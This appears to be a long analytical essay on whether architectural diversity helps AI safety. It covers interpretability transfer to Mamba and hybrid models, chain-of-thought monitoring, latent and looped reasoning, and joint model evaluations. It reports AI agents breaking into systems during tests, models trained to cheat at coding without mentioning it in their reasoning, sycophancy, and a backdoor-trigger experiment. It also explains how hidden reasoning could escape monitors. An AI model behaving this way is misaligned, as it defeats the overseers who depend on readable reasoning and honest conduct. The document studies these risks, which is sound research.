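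Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. So copying the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher's parameters or at least not away from them. If the two models start from unrelated parameters, Δ is no longer small and the argument fails.

Using different base models would therefore keep hidden traits from spreading between models, a protection that many products built on one open-weight model would lack. It wouldn't stop models from picking up habits visible in the training text, so the distillation dispute matters for variety too.

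Subliminal learning may be a narrower risk than it first seemed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If that is right, developers could avoid the effect by training without LoRA, and it would be a weaker reason to want different base models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but it is hard to tell whether LoRA caused it there because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its further-training service works.

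### The test incidents of 2026

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are a rougher test of independence. Google and Meta also had incidents during testing in 2026, and both involved the same testing contractor, Irregular.

Four developers with separately trained models thus had trouble in the same kind of setting within a year. That would be quite a coincidence if their failures were independent. It seems more likely that they had common causes, such as similar training to persist at difficult tasks or similar weaknesses in how companies isolate their tests. Either cause would mean that having several developers gave less protection than their number suggests.

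We can't tell from the incidents which cause mattered most. They also aren't four separate pieces of evidence about the models, because one contractor, Irregular, worked for two developers and is therefore a shared component, much like shared training data. Irregular's involvement in both cases doesn't establish that it was at fault. But if a contractor's test set-up has a weakness, every client that uses the set-up is exposed to it, however different their models are.

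## The case that a variety of architectures makes safety work harder

A model with a new architecture may make different mistakes, but researchers have to learn how to inspect it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Universality* that interpretability, the study of what a model's internal computations represent and do, has concentrated on transformers. If each new design needs its own tools, safety researchers may spend their time rebuilding existing tools while developers move on to more capable models.

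This extra work comes from variety in architecture, not in developer or training data. Researchers can use the same methods on five transformers from five companies, though they still have to fit most tools to each model separately. A new architecture adds to the work only where a tool depends on a feature specific to attention.

### What carries over and what doesn't

Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running vector at each position, which researchers call the residual stream:

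h(next layer) = h + F(h)

Here h is the vector and F is whatever the layer computes. Mamba models and hybrids have the same arrangement with a different F. Several safety tools use only h:

- A probe is a small classifier that reads h, for instance to tell whether the model internally treats a statement as true.
- Steering adds a vector to h to change behaviour. Researchers find the vector by averaging h over examples of a behaviour, such as refusing a request, and subtracting the average over examples without it.
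- A lens translates h from a middle layer into words the model is inclined to produce.

Other methods trace which earlier word influenced a later one, and many of them do this by reading the attention weights. A linear layer keeps only a running total, so it has no table of attention weights to read.

A researcher who records every key and query during the run can still work out the equivalent weights. In the "dog barked" example, with keys of 0, 2 and 1 and a query of 1, the weights are 0, 0.67 and 0.33. In 2024, Ameen Ali and colleagues found a similar implicit attention in Mamba. So part of what researchers lose is convenience. With the delta rule, the weights are also harder to interpret, because later tokens partly erase what earlier ones wrote and some weights can be negative.

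In patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. The method doesn't need attention weights and works on any architecture, provided researchers know which parts to copy.

### Early tests on Mamba and RWKV

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried the simpler tools on Mamba and on RWKV, another design with a fixed-size memory. Their closest comparison was between a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and BTLM, a 3-billion-parameter transformer trained on the same dataset.

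Steering worked weakly on both models, changing the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. It had little or no effect on refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The 7-billion-parameter RWKV also responded less on these two behaviours than a Llama 2 transformer of the same size. Also adding a steering vector to the fixed-size memory, which transformers lack, increased the effect slightly.

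The most safety-relevant test used models the team had trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The team trained probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" instead, then used the probes to find the right answers to hard questions that mentioned "Bob". The score is the chance that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Six probing methods scored 0.71 to 0.78 on Mamba and 0.52 to 0.75 on BTLM, and all six did better on Mamba. When the team used the probes to detect when a model was in its wrong-answer mode, scores were slightly lower on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

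These results are evidence against the strong claim that every new architecture needs new tools. But Paulo and colleagues didn't test methods for finding circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation.

Wang and colleagues at Fudan University compared two small models trained on the same data, Pythia, a transformer with 160 million parameters, and a Mamba with 130 million. They used sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that break a model's internal activations down into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing. For every feature in Pythia, they found the Mamba feature whose activity matched it best over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74. When they compared Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different random start, it was 0.76, so changing the architecture added very little to the differences between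 two training runs of the same model.

However, the best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. Complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A safety researcher looking for something like deception would be interested in the complex features.

The team then looked at how each model continues a repeated pattern, such as predicting "Potter" after "Harry" because "Harry Potter" appeared earlier. Both models store the earlier pair and look it up, but Mamba writes the information about "Potter" into its memory at the token after "Potter", so a tool that looked for it at the word itself would miss it. The researchers found this by patching, but only after they had applied the method to Mamba's memory and short convolutions.

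### How hybrids divide the work

Hybrids raise a further problem because their two kinds of layer depend on each other. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrid models eight pairs, such as mango=wood, and asked for the value paired with one key. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, the answer first appeared at one attention layer.

To find out what the linear layers contributed, they ran the model on two prompts with the same list, the first asking about "banana" and the second about "ginger". They copied the output of the three linear layers just before that attention layer, at the last position only, from the first run into the second. In 99% of trials, the model then answered the first prompt's question during the second run. Copying the three layers' fixed-size memories had the same effect. The linear layers had therefore built the query that the attention layer used to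 look up the match.

Attention weights alone would therefore show which entry a hybrid attended to, but not how it selected that entry. Other ordinary checks would also have missed these layers. Copying any one of the three by itself had no effect. When Zeng and colleagues removed all three, the share of attention on the right entry at the original attention layer fell from 83% to 6%, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers recovered the answer.

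The same study also gives some reason for optimism. The researchers swapped these query-building layers between Qwen, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and a hybrid version of IBM's Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. They used simple linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors, without changing either model's parameters. A 7-billion-parameter Granite model scored 0% without its own query-building layers and 94% with Qwen's in their place. The reverse swap was much less successful. In a version of Qwen cut off after the first look-up, the model scored 75% when intact, 35% with its query-building layers removed and 46% with Granite's in their place. So two different kinds of linear layer can learn compatible ways of doing a job, at least when the job is a look-up in a short list.

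### Do capable models converge?

If capable models generally end up with similar internals, a new architecture is less of a problem. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of the evidence is that as language and vision models get larger, the distances between items in their representations become more similar.

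Later work has questioned how much of this is real:

- *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to others holds only for one measure, which counts how many of an item's nearest neighbours two models have in common.
- Gröger and colleagues challenge the hypothesis on technical grounds in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). As *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises their objection, part of the apparent agreement may come from the growing number of chance correlations that are possible.
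- *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align, but rejects the idea that they are approaching an underlying truth.

The third objection matters little to someone who only wants a working tool. The first two matter more, because they cast doubt on whether the trend will continue as models improve.

Even if the distances between representations were identical in two models, researchers couldn't take a tool fitted to one and use it unchanged on the other. Suppose one model represents "true" along the direction (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), with everything else rotated to match. The distances are the same, but a probe or steering vector from the first model points in the wrong direction in the second. Researchers have to fit a translation between the models, as Zeng and colleagues did, or fit the tool again. Convergence would therefore save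 researchers from inventing new methods, but they would still have to apply those methods to each model.

### The global workspace outside Claude

A more recent finding is a good test of how quickly methods transfer. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a small part of a model's internal activity works like the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, holding concepts that the model can report, reason with and apply to different tasks. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

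Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to h in a middle layer changes the final layer's vectors at that position and later ones. It averages the effect over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, later position) / ∂h(middle layer, this position)

Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. In safety tests of Claude, these words sometimes included "fake" and "fictional" even when Claude hadn't written that it suspected a test. Anthropic found that suppressing these concepts could make Claude behave harmfully.

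Outside researchers have partly reproduced the finding. Anthropic asked the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda for *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, and he and two colleagues tried the method on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. He considers the core claims replicated. Changing a concept had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the tests with several languages and with typing errors worked. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because the experimenters made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions that needed two facts in sequence, replacing the final answer worked better than replacing the intermediate concept, so this test gave little support to the idea of a workspace.

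This may already have been a test on another architecture, because Qwen 3.6 27B may well be a hybrid. It has 64 layers, the same number as the hybrid Qwen3.5-27B, although some researchers list it as a transformer.

Mamba needed a modified lens. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, applied the original to h and built a second version for the fixed-size memory. They scored how reliably each could find a concept that the model needed but that was neither in the prompt nor the answer, with 1 as the maximum. These are results for a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2:

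| Task | Lens on h | Lens on memory | Both | Both, with memory scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

The last column is a check that the memory lens finds real information. Scrambling the memory removes most of the improvement, except in poetry, where the improvement was mostly spurious.

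One of their prompts is about what the state containing the Space Needle borders to the north. While Mamba-2 processed the words "its northern border", "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 words at every layer in the original lens, but still ranked first in one layer's memory. A safety monitor using only the original lens would no longer have detected it. This is the clearest evidence here that a tool built for transformers can seem to work on a new architecture and still miss something important.

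The researchers could also change the models' output. A modified editing method put the new concept among the five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials on Mamba-2 and in all 621 on an NVIDIA Nemotron hybrid. Getting a model to reason with the new concept was much harder. Anthropic's original method produced the right new answer in 7 of 90 trials on Mamba-2 and 15 of 90 on Nemotron. But it worked in only 5 of 90 on Pythia, a transformer about the size of the Mamba model, so the low scores may have more to do with small, weak models than with Mamba.

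At least one report, the LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, describes an outright failure. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far less capable than Claude, so a failure there wouldn't refute the claim about modern models. More tests should follow, since *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced ready-made lenses for 12 models, including some from the Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS families.

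It also isn't settled what a successful replication would prove. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow in a consistent way as they pass through a network. They take no position on whether this amounts to a workspace. Two architectures could both have such directions but organise their reasoning differently.

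Wang and Reid published a version of the lens for Mamba about two months after the original. That short delay somewhat weakens the argument against variety, but the delay could be much longer for a less popular architecture.

### Safety training and diffusion models

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests should carry over to other architectures more easily than interpretability methods do. Developers show the model good answers or reward it for giving them, which works on any network whose parameters they can adjust. The steering experiments don't show whether this training holds up equally well against determined users in every architecture, because steering hardly affected refusal in either Mamba or the matching transformer.

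Some newer training methods rely on a model's internals. Anthropic trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. The company attributes this to the model reasoning silently with the same representations it uses for speech. If another architecture uses more separate representations for the two, this training might improve what the model says more than what it does.

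Most diffusion language models are transformers, so researchers can still read their attention weights. But the Jacobian lens relies on the assumption that a word can affect only later positions. In a diffusion model such as LLaDA, words also affect earlier positions, and the model revises the whole passage many times. Researchers would have to decide which of these effects and revisions to include in the lens's average. Refusal training may also need to change if it relies on the model starting its answer with a refusal, because a diffusion model can fill in later words first.

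### The gap in size

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 1,000 times as many parameters as the largest pure Mamba model Wang and Reid tested and 80 times as many as the largest hybrid in Zeng's study.

Size can change how a model does even a simple task. In the Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters, Zeng and colleagues could redirect the look-up by transplanting one group of linear layers. In the 27- and 35-billion-parameter versions, they had to transplant several groups at once. A method that works on a small hybrid might therefore find nothing in a large one with the same architecture.

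The gap isn't mainly due to the computing power required, at least for the lens. Nanda's team fitted one to a Qwen3.5 hybrid with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight chips. They used only four prompts and did little checking, but the results looked reasonable. Outsiders with enough chips to run K3 could try the same on it, because its parameters are public. They depend on what the developers choose to test and publish for Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 Astra.

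## Whether new architectures would hide a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and people or other models can read it, so developers don't always need interpretability tools to see how a model reached an answer. Investigators relied on these records after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one of the investigations, said losing the records would have greatly undermined the work, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* Some new architectures let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

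### Why long reasoning has to pass through words

Information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 produced at the same position or an earlier one, but nothing from layer 11. The key-value cache doesn't change this, because only the layer that stored a set of keys and values can use them. The only route from the top of the network to the bottom is the token the model has just written. A chain of reasoning with more steps than the network has layers therefore has to go through written tokens.

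Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this into a number, building on a measure from Google DeepMind. It counts the longest chain of simple operations, each of which needs the result of the one before, that doesn't pass through readable text. For an ordinary transformer, this is roughly

depth = L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the length of each token's vector, n the length of the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from adding numbers in pairs, so that a sum of 1,024 numbers takes only ten rounds. Granite, the IBM model with 64 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a limit of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of about 64 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 5,248. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the whole chain can be about 5.2 million operations long, but a readable token interrupts it every 5,248.

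### Five cups and a long list of swaps

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal gave this idea a formal basis in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that a certain kind of fixed-depth circuit can solve. Most computer scientists believe that such circuits can't track every kind of changing state over inputs of any length, though nobody has proved it.

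If five cups start in the order A B C D E, swapping the first and third gives C B A D E, and then swapping the third and fifth gives C B E D A. A model that writes down the new order after each swap can follow any list of swaps that fits in its context, because each step is easy. If the model has to answer immediately, it has the same number of layers for ten swaps as for ten million, so it must fail beyond some length if the conjecture is right.

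Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that Mamba and many other state-space models share this limit. Mamba updates its memory one token at a time, but the updates are simple enough to combine in parallel, so the chain of dependent steps is much shorter than the text. Most hybrids therefore depend on written tokens for long reasoning, much as transformers do. The delta-rule layers in Kimi K3 allow a somewhat longer chain, an increase that Redwood Research considers moderate but still somewhat concerning.

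We can infer little from the theorem about what a particular model can do in one pass. Swaps can be combined in pairs, so a thousand take only about ten rounds, and a network with 64 layers has room for many more. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute says the complexity theorists he has asked think a limit on depth helps only if it is very low. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post published just before GPT-6 Astra's release, quotes his remark. Experiments are needed to find out whether a leading model could work out a harmful plan without writing out its reasoning.

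### The case for monitoring written reasoning

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should take advantage of this feature of transformers while it lasts. Their co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A chain of thought is monitorable to the extent that a reader can use it to detect or predict misbehaviour. They expected chains of thought to be monitorable because a model has to write out its intermediate steps on hard tasks and often does so on easier ones.

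In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) listed four threats to monitoring a model's reasoning: a drift away from readable English, training that directly rewards or penalises the written reasoning, training that affects it indirectly, and latent reasoning, which a model carries out in internal numbers. Latent reasoning is the most fundamental threat because the model no longer needs to write its reasoning down. It might still describe its plans out of habit, but further training could change that habit without making the model worse at hard tasks.

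### Coconut

Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced the best-known latent design, Coconut, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). An ordinary model feeds each token it picks back into the first layer, while Coconut feeds back the last layer's vector instead. After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to writing tokens and gives its answer. To train it, the researchers started with examples of written reasoning and replaced the written steps with latent ones in stages.

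A token from Granite's vocabulary carries at most about 17 bits of information. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, though a model wouldn't use all of them. The extra room may let the model keep several options open, while a written sentence usually commits it to one. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes work in which a model holds several lines of reasoning in one vector.

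Hao's team tested Coconut on GPT-2:

| Method | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Logic puzzles with dead ends (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |

Coconut did better on problems where the model had to search among alternatives and worse on ordinary mathematics. It is also awkward to train, because each latent step can be computed only after the one before it, while an ordinary transformer can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel. There is also no large collection of recorded latent thoughts to learn from, as there is of human writing.

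With 1,000 latent steps, a Coconut version of Granite would have the same 5.2 million operations as before, but no readable tokens in the chain. A newer design, the full-bandwidth transformer (Wang and colleagues, 2026), passes internal vectors forward alongside written tokens. Hidden reasoning could be harder to notice in this design, since the model would still produce a normal-looking chain of thought. Redwood Research considers scaled-up versions of this design among the most concerning architectures.

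### Models that repeat their layers

A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives an example with four layers, where the second and third run three times. The layers run in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so each token gets eight layers of processing from a four-layer network. Unlike Coconut, the model doesn't carry its final vector over to the next token, so each chain of unwritten reasoning ends when the model writes a token.

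Jonas Geiping and colleagues built the best-known example, Huginn, in 2025. It has two opening layers, a block of four layers that repeats, and two closing layers, so 32 repeats give 132 layers of processing. Scores on reasoning tests rose with more repeats, though the gains eventually levelled off.

Later models have got bigger but loop less. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* is the source of most of the figures below. Its author asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to summarise the papers and hadn't read most of them, so the figures need some caution.

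| Model | Parameters | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training, up to 64 in tests |
| Ouro (2025) | Up to 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Loopie (July 2026) | 20 billion, 2 billion per token | 2 |

Ouro matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters, according to its developers. Loopie was the largest looped model in published research when the post appeared. Another 2026 release, the 3-billion-parameter Nanbeige 4.2, also repeats layers.

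How far developers take looping will depend on how much computing power and memory it saves. Kahn's Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (2026) cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. But the summary of Loopie's paper describes a long-standing finding that, for the same computation, adding parameters works better than adding loops. Looping more clearly saves memory, because repeated layers share their parameters. If a few loops give most of the benefit, developers will have little reason to use hundreds.

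### Does a leading developer use one?

OpenAI very probably uses recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. The Information reported on 1 September 2026 that part of the model uses it, but only to a limited extent so that the model's chain of thought stays readable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but didn't deny that Astra uses the technique. He said that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI also rejected any suggestion that Astra was moving to reasoning without natural language, according to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026).

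Redwood Research estimates that ordinary scaling raises depth by about 22% a year, which would double it over the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra. By that estimate, a factor of two makes Astra no deeper than one would expect of an ordinary transformer released in 2026. The comparison doesn't show how much depth increased from Astra's immediate predecessor, because OpenAI hasn't said how deep that model is.

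Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger model without loops could also do more computation before each token. This is a good reply to the claim that any loop is dangerous. But a developer may be able to increase the number of loops with little or no further training, whereas it can't make an ordinary model deeper after training it. Greenblatt worries that Astra now uses few loops and that OpenAI could increase the number in this way. This seems possible, because Huginn ran well with 64 loops after training that rarely used so many. But other looped models have become unreliable when run with more loops than they were trained with, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which kind Astra resembles.

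Several critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* repeats a report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique. The report reached Mynet through two other outlets and doesn't establish that either company uses the technique.

However, Google DeepMind has released a smaller model, DiffusionGemma, that uses a different form of latent reasoning. It passes both words and internal vectors from one round of revision to the next. By Redwood Research's count, this gives it a high unwritten depth, while diffusion models that pass on only words, such as LLaDA, have a low one. BDH-CQ also revises its answers internally, but it solves only grid puzzles.

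### Three ways to lose readable reasoning

A new architecture can let a model reason without writing its reasoning down. Training can also make a model less honest in what it writes, even if the architecture stays the same. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that GPT-4o could catch the stronger o3-mini cheating at programming tasks by reading its chain of thought. They also found that heavy training that penalised a model for reasoning about cheating taught it to keep cheating without writing about it.

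Ordinary reinforcement learning, which scores a model's results but not its reasoning, seems less harmful. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), two training runs caused no material loss of monitorability on average. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the chain of thought became shorter and less informative.

The third cause is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) measures this by how long people take to do the tasks that models can do this way. For frontier models, that time is now minutes, and it has doubled roughly every year since 2019. As it rises, models need to write down their steps for fewer tasks.

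A model's architecture is hard to separate from its ability to reason without writing its steps down, because depth probably contributes to both. In the same research, models needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to handle tasks twice as long. If that held generally, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. But the estimate has several confounders, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one, because repetition adds no room for new knowledge.

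OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, attributes the decline to more intelligent models rather than to architecture, according to Gizmodo. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons for a broader decline:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.
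- Models have become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning.
- Better pre-training makes them more capable without written reasoning.

OpenAI's researchers have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, but they have an interest in defending their design. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear and that public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. The best test would be to compare Astra with an otherwise similar model that doesn't loop. Without that comparison, the decline isn't evidence against looped transformers in particular.

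### How much is there to lose?

A model's written reasoning has never been a complete record of how it reached its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined the cases where a model used the hint to choose its answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Someone who trusted the written reasoning would often have been wrong about why the model chose its answer.

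These tests probably understate how well monitoring works in the most serious cases, because using a hint takes very little reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites research in which models had to reveal their reasoning when tasks were hard enough. Carrying out a long, complicated plan is more like those tasks than like copying a hint. An incomplete record of a model's reasoning can still be very useful, as it was after the Hugging Face attack, but a clean record doesn't prove that the model is safe.

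Another reply is that researchers may learn to decode latent reasoning. Joshua Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) that they can often work out what the model's internal vectors encode. Besides the Jacobian lens, Anthropic has trained networks that describe a model's activations in ordinary language. A looped model might be slightly easier to study than an ordinary one of the same depth, because it reuses the same layers on every pass.

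Redwood Research doubts that such methods can fully replace written reasoning and expects them to work less well as models grow. That seems reasonable, because a model first learns to predict human text, so the words in its written reasoning start out meaning roughly what they mean to people. Latent vectors don't start with human meanings, and training can give them whatever meaning helps the next step. A decoder that recovers some of those meanings is useful, but researchers also need a way to tell what it has missed.

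### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI has tried to keep a rule against supervising a model's reasoning during training. Pachocki says the company hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users mainly to protect it from such supervision, and secondarily to prevent distillation. The rule addresses the problem Baker and colleagues found. It doesn't limit how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and it is getting harder to apply as reasoning becomes mixed with messages that OpenAI does supervise.

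OpenAI also calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research. It goes further in Astra's system card, saying it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo points out that the card doesn't explain how OpenAI would define the limit. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 describes OpenAI's current models and isn't a promise about later ones.

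## Coordinating safety practices across different models and countries

OpenAI's promise to keep its models' reasoning readable doesn't bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. When many developers can build powerful systems, one developer's precautions do less good if the others don't take them. Developers or governments could share capability tests, incident reports, safeguards against misuse, and laws that apply above a certain level of training computation or revenue.

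Architecture causes problems mainly for laws based on the amount of computation, because a more efficient design can reach the same ability with less computation. The other three depend much more on what developers let outsiders see and whether they release their models' weights.

### Two companies test each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. An auditing agent built on Claude started from 250 prompts and held long simulated conversations with each model, and Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations. OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, and every model except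 o3 showed some sycophancy.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. Claude resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to make models invent facts, it refused to answer up to 70% of the time.

Neither company treated the results as a ranking, for several practical reasons:

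- Anthropic left out o3-pro because its tools didn't suit the interface that model needed. It also couldn't use tests that read a model's private reasoning.
- OpenAI left out some tests because the two companies structure developers' messages differently.
- Anthropic ran Claude with extended thinking off, while OpenAI usually left reasoning on, so the two reports describe Claude in different settings.
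- People had found some of OpenAI's test prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models. OpenAI then replayed the same prompts to Claude.

The last problem can badly distort a comparison. Suppose two models are each vulnerable to 10% of all possible attacks, independently. If testers keep only attacks that work on the first model, it fails the whole test and the second fails 10% of it, although they are equally robust. OpenAI's selection was probably less extreme, but it favoured Claude.

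Anthropic's choice of judge could also have favoured Claude. Claude Opus 4 usually wasn't told which model it was scoring, but the bias towards similar models that Goel and colleagues found can occur without that information. Claude's good scores for o3 are therefore more convincing than its good scores for other Claude models.

None of these problems came from architecture. The tests involve sending text to a model and reading its replies, so they would work just as well on a hybrid. But the exercise did need permission, because although anyone can pay to use a rival's model, only the developer can relax the safety filters around it. Both companies did so for these tests.

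### What governments test

Several governments have AI safety institutes, and a network of them has run three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, which used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) presents it as a proof of concept. An open-weight model suits joint testing because each institute can run an identical copy, while a closed model may change between one institute's test and the next.

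The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). A model that refuses a request in English may accept it in Swahili. An automatic judge may also be less accurate in Swahili, so testers have to check the judge as well as the model.

In the third exercise, published in July 2025, the institutes tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. They aimed to agree on methods, not to rank models. UK AISI lists nine participants: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network has done useful work on methods, but the list for this test, its most relevant, doesn't include the United States, which helped lead the first exercise, or China. Those two countries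 build most of the leading models.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested Chinese models on its own. In 2025, it found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. That is twice Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag for open-weight models in 2026. A politician could quote whichever figure suits an argument, but the two don't contradict each other because they come from different tests and cover different models.

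CAISI didn't need the developers' help for this kind of work because the weights were public. But CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. K3's overall cyber score is therefore based on one benchmark with 41 tasks, while the other models' scores use many more.

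On the scale used for that score, an increase of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half of a set of tasks (odds of 1 to 1) would solve about 91% with 400 more points (10 to 1) and about 99% with 800 more (100 to 1). The scale lets testers compare models that took different tests, provided the tests measure the same underlying skill. The testers had only one benchmark for K3, so they couldn't check this condition very well.

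K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, on any of the 41 tasks. The best models achieved it on 20 tasks on average. This difference is more informative than K3's overall score of 32%, because a partial exploit is much less useful to an attacker.

K3 succeeded in one of ten simulated attacks on a company network. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10%, an attacker who could try ten times would have a 65% chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the rate against a real company could be much lower.

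### Laws that count computation

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D the number of training tokens. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter when the model processes a token and four more when training adjusts it.

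Architecture affects whether a model exceeds the threshold, because a mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token. Training a dense model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the threshold. Training a mixture of experts of the same total size on the same data, with 50 billion parameters used per token, takes 6 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

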